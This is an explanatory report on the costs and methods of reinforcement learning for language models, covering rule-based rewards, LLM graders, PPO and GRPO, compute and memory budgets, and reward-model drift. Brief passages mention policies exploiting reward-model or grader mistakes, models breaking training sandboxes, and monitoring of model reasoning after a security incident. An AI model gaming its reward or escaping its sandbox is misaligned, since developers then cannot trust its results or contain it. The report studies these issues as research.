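In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied rewards from language models that grade responses against written criteria, rather than from rule-based checkers. They screened 52 models as graders and chose 12 to supply rewards for training Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained Qwen3 models.

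Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open-weight model, as the grader scored on average 0.01 lower than those trained with the best grader tested, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than with the expensive models. A grader's agreement with those models only roughly predicted how well it would work in training. GPT-oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with GPT-oss 20B scored 0.37 on the medical tasks, while the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46.

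Not every cheap grader works. The weakest grader left the smallest policy well below its starting score, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that graded its own responses ended up worse than before training. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing the training results, so a developer with a new task might not know in advance which cheap grader to pick. They also did not train any policy with the three expensive models, or test specifically for biases that a policy could exploit.

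### Improvement from random rewards

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that training needs a positive J. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A reward for format alone added 13.8 points, and a reward for matching wrong answers added 24.1. The wrong-answer experiment used the dataset that Zhu and Kang later found to contain many correct answers, but that can't explain the gain from random rewards.

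Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse in the original experiments, and that even the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to a bias in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change the probability of each token. With a typical limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.02 to 0.024 before the limit applies. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its upper limit, because that would be more than 1. Random updates can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions in the style of Python code, without running any, and is more often correct when it does. Random rewards made it write this way more often.

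A competing explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on new problems that could not have been in the training data and found that only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 models more likely to recall memorized answers.

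Neither explanation accounts for all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias in GRPO is too small to provide a useful signal, and found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) randomised the questions as well. It trained a version of OLMo 2 on sequences of random tokens, with random rewards, but kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

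Recalled test answers are unlikely to explain a gain this large from meaningless questions. It seems more likely that the model could already solve many of the problems and training made it do so more reliably. In a critique of several reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that any claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. Comparing the result with a run on random rewards is also useful, because it shows how much of a gain depends on the reward being correct.

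### Tasks with no reliable check

Many tasks people give language models have no answer key. A program can count the words in a condolence letter and confirm that it mentions the right name, but it can't determine whether the tone is kind. Advice about a career or a family dispute depends on the person's circumstances and values, and its results may not be known for years. Even in mathematics, an ordinary written proof has no final answer to compare with a reference. Tests can show that code works, but not whether another programmer could understand it.

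Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek used supervised data from human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Training only on tasks with rule-based rewards can leave a model weak at general requests. R1-Zero, which was trained this way, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 but only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses to general requests with those of another model. The final DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 87.6% on AlpacaEval. Its training added reward models, but also supervised fine-tuning and a wider range of tasks, so the reward accounts for only part of the difference.

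## What each method costs in data and computing

Rule-based rewards are much cheaper than human feedback for short mathematics problems, because a program can compare a final answer with a stored one in a fraction of a second, without any human labels. They may not be much cheaper for tasks that need long responses, because developers also have to pay for the problems, for hardware to hold the models and for every response the policy generates. Generation is usually the largest expense, and many tasks with automatic checks now need far longer responses than ordinary chat.

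### Paying for comparisons

AI developers rarely publish what they pay for human comparisons. SemiAnalysis estimates that Scale AI, once one of their largest data contractors, had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024. This gives only a rough idea of the market, since the figure includes other kinds of data.

Suppose a labeller costs $40 an hour and takes six minutes to read two long responses and choose between them. Each comparison costs $4, so 50,000 comparisons cost $200,000. Collecting three opinions on each pair, as OpenAI tried in its work on summaries, would raise the total to $600,000. Longer responses and specialist subjects increase the price further.

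Feedback from a language model costs much less. DeepSeek-V3 judged each of the 66,000 pairs in DeepSeek's helpfulness dataset four times, making at least 264,000 judgements. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no separate cost for these, but it reports that producing about 800,000 SFT examples, also machine-made, took 5,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or $10,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is just over a cent per example, not counting the cost of the people who checked some of the results.

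### Paying for tasks with a check

A mathematics task needs only a question and a correct answer. Training a model to use software also requires an environment, which is a copy of the program or website where the model can act, and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded. Barber and Denain (2026), in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, collected prices from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build environments.

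Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A very complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product like Slack. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 replica used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and a lab that wants exclusive use of the material pays four to five times as much.

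Much of the money goes to quality control. The interviewees' main requirement was that a model can't get a high reward without solving the task, and graders rarely meet it on the first attempt. Tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Managing the experts who write the tasks and checking their work is harder than finding them.

A developer pays for a task once and can use it to train any number of models, because a test suite works the same way whichever policy wrote the code. But tasks become less useful as models improve. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Preference data is reusable too, but a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, so long-running RLHF may need new comparisons and a retrained reward model. Guo and colleagues gave the extra computing this retraining needs as one reason for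 not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks.

Spending on environments is growing quickly but still small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in *The Information*, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion, about double the 2025 figure.

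### PPO and its critic

Training makes responses that score better than expected more likely. A response's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward. Using raw rewards instead would give the right update on average, but the updates would vary much more between batches.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, estimates the expected reward with a critic, also called a value network. This extra neural network predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. For the earlier question about primes below 20, the critic might predict 0.6 at the start of a response but only 0.1 after the response wrongly counts 1 as a prime. The drop gives the tokens that contain the error a negative advantage. A good critic can therefore help locate a mistake even though the reward applies to the whole response.

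PPO also limits how far each update can go. For every token, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the response, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. An ε of 0.2 gives the 20% limit mentioned earlier. Once a token with a positive advantage reaches it, raising the token's probability further gains nothing.

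The critic has to learn alongside the policy. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, note that a critic can work well with careful tuning, but that it adds settings to tune, engineering work and another network to train and maintain.

### GRPO and the group average

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expected reward. The advantage of response i is

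A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are therefore

- correct responses: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- incorrect responses: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The advantages add up to zero, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including any sensible steps in a wrong answer. GRPO then applies the same limit on updates as PPO.

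If the eight responses are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves 0. (A tiny constant added to the standard deviation avoids dividing by zero.) The rewards then have no effect on the update, even though the developer has used computing to generate all eight responses.

This waste can be large. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G responses in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem the policy solves 2% of the time, that probability is about 72% with 16 responses and 8% with 128. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

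*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, describes a way to reduce the waste. The system first makes 16 trial attempts at each task. It makes another 128 only if the pass rate falls within a set range, so a task dropped at the first stage uses 16 attempts instead of 144.

Small groups also make the average reward unreliable. With four responses, the average of pass-or-fail rewards can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, whatever the policy's true success rate. According to Zeng and colleagues, even industrial training runs often use 16 responses per prompt or fewer, because generating them takes a lot of computing. They propose moving each group's average part of the way towards the whole batch's average. In mathematics training with four responses per question, this worked better than using the group's own average.

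Many developers have also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that it biases the objective without improving results. Without the division, the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

PPO and GRPO can each be used with either source of reward. The original Tülu 3 recipe used PPO with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek used GRPO with reward models in the last stage of training R1. In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook, Lambert describes several projects that succeeded at RLHF with simpler algorithms that, like GRPO, have no critic.

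### What has to fit in memory

The choice of algorithm greatly affects memory use because a network in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. In a common set-up, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for its value, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the value and 8 for two running averages kept by the optimiser. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB during training and 14 GB when frozen.

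PPO in its usual RLHF form uses four models. It trains the policy and the critic, and keeps the reward model and the reference model frozen. If all four have 7 billion parameters, they need 112 + 112 + 14 + 14 = 252 GB of memory. The table compares this with other combinations.

| Algorithm and reward | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward model | Policy, critic | Reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
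| PPO, rules | Policy, critic | Reference model | 238 GB |
| GRPO, reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| GRPO, rules | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO, rules, no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |

Going from the first row to the last saves 140 GB, of which 112 GB comes from dropping the critic and 14 GB each from dropping the reward model and the reference model. RLHF can also drop the critic by switching to GRPO or another algorithm that doesn't use one. Replacing the reward model with rules then saves only another 10%.

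These totals leave out the memory needed for the calculations themselves. An update stores intermediate results, and generation keeps a cache of earlier calculations, which grows as the response gets longer. Microsoft AI found that this cache was the main bottleneck for single-turn tasks, where responses could reach 128,000 tokens. Large systems also keep extra copies of the policy on the chips that generate responses.

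The models need not all be the same size. Training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT would take 2,800 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, while its 6-billion-parameter reward model takes 12 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek gave R1's helpfulness reward model the same architecture as R1, with 671 billion parameters, which would take about 1,300 GB at 2 bytes each.

### How a training step divides

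Generating responses is the slow part of a training step, because the policy produces one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. A standard reward model can score a finished response in a single pass, and the policy update can also process all the response's tokens at once. Replacing such a reward model with a rule therefore saves relatively little time.

Measurements of how much training time goes to generating responses vary widely. *APRIL* (2025), a paper on speeding up generation, reports more than 90% of total runtime. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, reports 50–80% of each step. In its largest reinforcement learning job, Microsoft AI used 4,096 chips to generate responses and 768 to update the policy, so generation took 84% of the chips.

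In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a lower share when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on software engineering tasks. Steps without failures averaged 366 seconds, with 54% of that time spent on generation, 23% on updating the policy and 15% on starting the environments. Each attempt needed its own isolated copy of the software, and launching many at once overloaded the network and the host machines. When environments failed, steps averaged 513 seconds. Such failures occurred about once in ten steps in Alibaba's production system.

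A few very long responses can delay a whole training step. If 127 responses take three minutes and one takes ten, most of the hardware is idle for seven minutes. *APRIL* reduces the waiting by starting more responses than the step needs, stopping when enough have finished and continuing the rest in later steps. Another solution is to update the policy while other chips keep generating. The responses then come from a slightly older version of the policy, so the data are no longer fully on-policy. Microsoft AI mostly does this in its large runs and uses strictly on-policy training for smaller experiments and debugging. *RollArt* combines simultaneous generation and updating with other changes, and reduced step times by a factor of 1.31 to 2.05 compared with other systems.

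The best hardware also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared two groups of Nvidia chips with similar total costs. On a game with many short turns, the group with more computing power took as little as 53% of the other group's time. On mathematics problems with long reasoning, the group with more memory bandwidth took 49–79% of the other group's time.

### Reasoning and tool use make rollouts long

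Microsoft AI recorded how long each of 1 million rollouts took during one day of a production run. The table gives the medians, which Lambert reproduced in his lecture at Cornell. A turn is one message from the model, which may include a request to a tool.

| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
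| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Competitive programming takes a long time despite having only one turn, probably because the model reasons at length before answering. In software engineering, the model reads files, changes code and runs tests, and each result adds to the text it must process on the next turn. If every turn added the same amount of text and the system reread everything each time, 249 turns would involve about 125 times as much reading as going through the final text once. Microsoft AI avoids most of this rereading by storing the results of earlier processing. In its production runs, stored results were available for 97–98% of the text the model needed.

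A 93-minute rollout takes up less than 93 minutes of a chip's time, because each chip runs several rollouts at once and some of the time is spent waiting for tools. RLVR's checks use almost no computing, but long rollouts can still make it use more than RLHF overall. The extra computing is due to the type of task rather than the reward, since generating attempts at the same software tasks would take just as much computing if a reward model scored them.

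Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of this generation from what the computing could otherwise earn. xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, and a typical attempt at a frontier task used about 100,000 tokens, so each attempt used $1.50 of computing. If a developer makes 64 attempts at a task on each of five passes through the data, the total is $480. Mechanize expected longer attempts to raise the cost per task about fivefold within a year, to the $2,400 that Barber and Denain quote. That is more than most tasks cost to build.

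Mechanize sells such tasks, so it benefits from the argument that buyers should pay for better ones. The price of access to a model also includes any profit margin for the seller. Other estimates differ widely. In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one estimate for a hard software task was $10 to $1,000, and someone replied that this was too low by a factor of 10 or 100.

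According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers pay for supervised and preference fine-tuning by the number of tokens in their dataset. Reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, costs $100 per hour of training. Dataset size would be a poor measure of the computing used in reinforcement learning, because the model generates most of the text it trains on.

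### What DeepSeek paid

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures for a large run, the training of R1-Zero. It took 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses in total. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long for the first 8,200 steps and twice that afterwards. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $202,000, which is just under 4 cents per response, or about 61 cents for each group of 16.

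The final R1 model took another 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000. With the $10,000 for SFT data, the total came to $294,000. These figures don't separate out the cost of the reward models, because R1's later training mixed both kinds of reward. That training used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps.

The total covers only H800 time, so it excludes salaries, the cost of training the underlying model, and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. According to Lambert's textbook, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, so reinforcement learning and the related data work for R1 added only about 5%. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that PPO training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3. These two percentages can't be used to compare the rewards fairly, because the models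 and tasks were also very different.

An experiment can take about as much computing as a final training run. Lambert notes that a single experiment in research on scaling reinforcement learning now takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, each costs $20,000 to $200,000. By comparison, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours.

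### Running the tests and graders

Testing code takes more computing than comparing two numbers because each program has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything else. According to SemiAnalysis, the main difficulties are that sandboxes take time to start, the number in use changes constantly, and the model may break them, for example by creating a million files and exhausting the memory.

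Slow tests can limit what developers train on. Guo and colleagues explained that DeepSeek had not used reinforcement learning widely on software engineering because the evaluations took too long. As a result, R1 improved on DeepSeek-V3 much less in software engineering than in mathematics. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with V3's 42.0%. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with V3's 39.2%.

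Tasks without an answer key often need a language model as the grader, which can use as much hardware as the policy. *DeepTrans* (2025) trained a model to translate with GRPO on 16 GPUs, using eight to train the policy and eight to run DeepSeek-V3 as the grader. Grading therefore took about half of the run's 2,000 GPU-hours. A grader that needs less computing may do nearly as well, as Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues found on medical, legal and financial tasks.

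A grader that compares responses with each other, as some of Microsoft AI's do, can need more computing than one that scores them separately. For a group of 16 responses, separate scoring takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair would take 120.

Hardware reserved for a grader may be idle most of the time, because the grader has nothing to score until responses are finished. Gao and colleagues found that GPUs reserved for computing rewards had only 7.4% utilization on average. Moving this work to a shared service that scales with demand raised reward GPU utilization from 6% to 88% and halved rollout time per step.

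Safety monitoring can also require more computing. Lambert reports that after a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI said monitoring its models' reasoning took about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

### At most one bit per check

Long rollouts are also expensive for the amount of feedback they produce. A check that returns only pass or fail gives at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. If the policy passes with probability p, the average information in bits is

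H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 50%, 0.81 when it is 25% and 0.14 when it is 2%. At 0% or 100%, the result is certain in advance and carries no information, so a group that all passes or all fails is useless.

A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information per response, however long the task takes. R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses could therefore provide at most 5.3 million bits from the accuracy check, or about 0.67 megabytes, from a run that used 101,000 GPU-hours. In Microsoft AI's data, a median software rollout lasted 13 times as long as a median mathematics rollout, but its result could provide no more information.

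Partial credit raises the limit. A program run on three tests can pass none, one, two or all of them, so its score can carry up to two bits. A reward model's score can take many more values, and can rank responses that a simple check would score the same. But the model's information about human preferences comes from its training labels, and each comparison supplies at most one bit. Training on 66,000 comparisons therefore supplies at most 66,000 bits, however many responses the model later scores.

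A one-bit reward can still change a policy a great deal, because pretraining has already given the policy most of the knowledge it needs. The reward only has to make some of the policy's existing ways of answering more likely. Supervised fine-tuning gives much denser feedback, since the example specifies every token. Barber and Denain note that supervised fine-tuning needs only one good attempt at a task, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different results. One startup founder told them that labs behind the frontier tend to be more interested in using environments for supervised fine-tuning, partly because very large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build.

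### Post-training's growing share of computing

SemiAnalysis wrote in an earlier article that laboratories generally spent little on reinforcement learning, especially compared with pretraining. But it has since estimated that, at Anthropic and OpenAI, the share of post-training and reinforcement learning grows from 5% to 55% by late 2026.

These figures come from an analyst, and those for the later quarters are projections. They combine every kind of post-training, so they do not show how much of the growth comes from rule-based rewards. Lambert attributes the high cost to tasks that take hours or days, language-model graders, monitoring, and the memory needed for long rollouts. He expects fewer groups to be able to afford complete frontier post-training, as happened with pretraining around the start of 2023.

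## Why a reward model loses accuracy as the language model changes

Developers usually train a reward model on responses from an early version of the policy and then use it to score all later versions. As training continues, the policy's responses look less like the ones that labellers compared. This mismatch is one source of reward-model coupling, which also depends on which language model the reward model started from and how widely its scores vary across the responses the policy tends to produce.

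### Old comparisons and new responses

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting more labels of the same kind may not help. They assume that a reward model generally can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the compromise that best fits the responses common in the data, which come from the SFT model. But each policy update needs accurate scores for the current policy's responses, and the best compromise for those is generally different. More comparisons of SFT responses only bring the reward model closer to the best fit for SFT responses. Even with unlimited labels and training, the policy may therefore never become the one people would like best.

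Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 100 words and shorter ones after that, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. The SFT model writes answers of 20 to 80 words, so the reward model learns that longer is better, which is correct for those answers. Training then pushes the policy to write 150-word answers, where the rule is wrong. Even a million more comparisons of short answers would not correct the rule, because it is right for all of them.

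The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to represent preferences exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for every policy. Training on unlimited labels would find them, because a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. But real datasets are finite, and a response with a probability of one in a billion is very unlikely to appear in 50,000 comparisons.

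Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how the source of the training comparisons affects a reward model's accuracy. They trained five reward models for one policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used a stronger reward model in place of human labellers. One learned only from the policy's own responses, and another only from responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The first ranked pairs of the policy's responses correctly 66.0% of the time, and the second 58.7%. On UltraFeedback's responses, the first scored 63.0% and the second 76.2%, so a developer who tested them only on the public data would have picked the one that was less accurate on this policy's responses.

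### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues proposed getting more out of the old ones. A person's preference between two texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them, so the labels remain valid when the policy changes. What changes is how often such texts occur. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each pair's loss by

w = [π(y₁|x) / π_SFT(y₁|x)] · [π(y₂|x) / π_SFT(y₂|x)]

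where y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, π is the current policy and π_SFT is the SFT model that wrote them. If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair counts 1.5 times.

These weights can become extreme. If each token in a 50-token response becomes 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 117 times as likely. A few pairs could then dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power of 0.001.

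Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so the researchers retrained it after every 100,000 responses. A run of 300,000 responses therefore used three reward models. At each switch, they also reset PPO's critic and began measuring the KL penalty from the policy at that point, because the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy. Retraining more often gave worse results, possibly because the critic is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

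The method improved on standard PPO in all the main comparisons. The table shows how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training labels and also judged the results.

| Task and policy | Standard PPO | With three reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
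| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains in chat were much smaller. Only the first row averages several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method needed no new labels, and the two extra reward models increased training time by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes.

The evidence that the weights caused the improvement is weaker. In a separate set of single runs on summaries, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and only moving the reference for the KL penalty gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The weights also barely differed from 1, because raising the ratios to a power of 0.001 turns the maximum ratio of 10 into a weight of 1.002 and a ratio of one in a billion into 0.98. The experiments did not include a reward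 model retrained with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain could come from replacing one imperfect reward model with another that makes different mistakes.

A toy problem with full-strength weights supports the theory more directly. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a neural network with four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model quickly lost accuracy, and the true reward rose and then fell. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

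### Reward models built on a different language model

In the best-of-N experiment described earlier, where RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results well, Malik and colleagues had Tülu 3 8B SFT write responses to questions from seven benchmarks. They chose a fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many questions right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Before this training, the Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table groups the reward models by the language model they started from and the data they learned from. The best-of-16 and PPO scores use different sets of benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

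| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, data includes Tülu prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, data from other prompts only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

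All nine reward models in the first row brought the policy to about 60, despite large differences in their benchmark scores. The best result, 60.7, came from the model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Very poor reward models did harm, so the benchmark can help rule those out.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses. Yet PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the first group. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in post-training. One of the three was also trained on the same preference data as several of the Tülu reward models, so a difference in data can't explain its result.

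The cause remains uncertain. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they are built on or its relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tülu policy towards Llama's style instead of better answers, but the experiments did not test this. They also covered only one policy, one algorithm and three reward models from the other branch of the family. A second KL coefficient did not close the gap.

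The researchers advise applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model rather than downloading the finished reward model. Public reward models therefore save less in RLHF than their benchmark scores suggest.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt and has no critic. Their experiments used two responses per prompt, so each response's advantage is its score minus the other's. If one reward model scores the responses 0.61 and 0.60, the advantages are +0.01 and −0.01. If another scores them 1.4 and −0.2, the advantages are +1.6 and −1.6. Both reward models rank the responses the same way and are equally accurate,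 but the second gives a learning signal 160 times as large.

Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are two responses sampled independently from the policy. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times as long. The gradient is small when the variance is low, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly enough during training to make up for this. The result also holds for the true reward that the reward model is meant to represent. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so the researchers checked its implications in ordinary training.

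One test divided the scores of the stronger reward model, which stood in for human judgement, by 1,000 on half of the prompts. The resulting reward model was still perfectly accurate, because every ranking stayed the same, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five ordinary reward models. The policy improved more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, an ordinary reward model even worked better than training directly on the stronger model's original scores, which had a variance of 0.26. Accuracy matters more with longer training, because the policy can start to exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes.

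Variance alone is not a reliable guide to a good reward model. Its correlation with the true improvement after one epoch was 0.83 in the main experiment, but only 0.41 in a repeat with a smaller policy. An average of variance and accuracy had higher correlations, 0.94 and 0.89 respectively. These figures come from only a handful of reward models.

The effect also depends on the algorithm. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, which would largely cancel a uniform shrinking of those scores, so the artificial reward model should be less of a handicap with GRPO. But when real quality differences are tiny, the division also magnifies noise in the scores. Many developers have dropped the division and so lose this protection against low variance.

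Reward variance depends on which responses the policy produces, so the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. For example, one reward model might give a high score only to explanations with a worked example, and another only to explanations with an analogy. A policy that sometimes uses worked examples but almost never uses analogies can learn from the first, but the second gives nearly all its responses the same low score. A policy with the opposite tendencies would learn more from the second.

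When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, the reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the policy. The reward model that was least accurate on the original RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but this did not carry over to the true reward.

### What it costs to keep a reward model current

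The most direct remedy is to retrain the reward model on human comparisons of the current policy's responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated the reward model and policy about once a week with new comparisons. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process, with human preferences collected in weekly batches and new responses from the latest version of the model.

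This addresses the cause of the problem, but the developer has to pay for new labels in each round. At the earlier assumed price of $4 per comparison, five rounds of 50,000 comparisons cost $1 million. Old comparisons are still useful, so the developer doesn't have to replace all of them. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, when three quarters of the prompts had comparisons of the policy's own responses, the reward model was 65.6% accurate on those responses, almost the same as when all the prompts had them. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses was 73.2%, ten points higher than without any old data.

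A cheaper version collects new responses but uses an existing reward model to label them. Ackermann and colleagues report that Llama 3 and a project called RLHF Workflow both used this method over several rounds of DPO. The policy then trains on its own recent responses, but the labels still contain any mistakes the reward model makes.

Other methods are meant to adapt the reward model without new human labels. Ackermann and colleagues tested one that samples ten responses to each prompt, groups those with the same meaning and treats a response from the largest group as the preferred one. This assumes that the policy's most common answer is the best. On summaries with the smallest Pythia model, the method won 57.1% of comparisons, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO, and its results varied widely between runs.

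Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, used labelled data from one domain and unlabelled data from another. While the reward model learns from the labels, a second part of the network tries to tell the two domains apart, and training changes the model's internal representation of the text to make this harder. The aim is for the reward to depend on features that both domains share. They also proved a bound on the error:

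error on new data ≤ error on old data + (K/2) · W

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match the other, and K limits how quickly the reward can change as the text changes. A reward model that is accurate on the old data can therefore become much less accurate only if the new data are far from the old data or its scores change sharply as the text changes.

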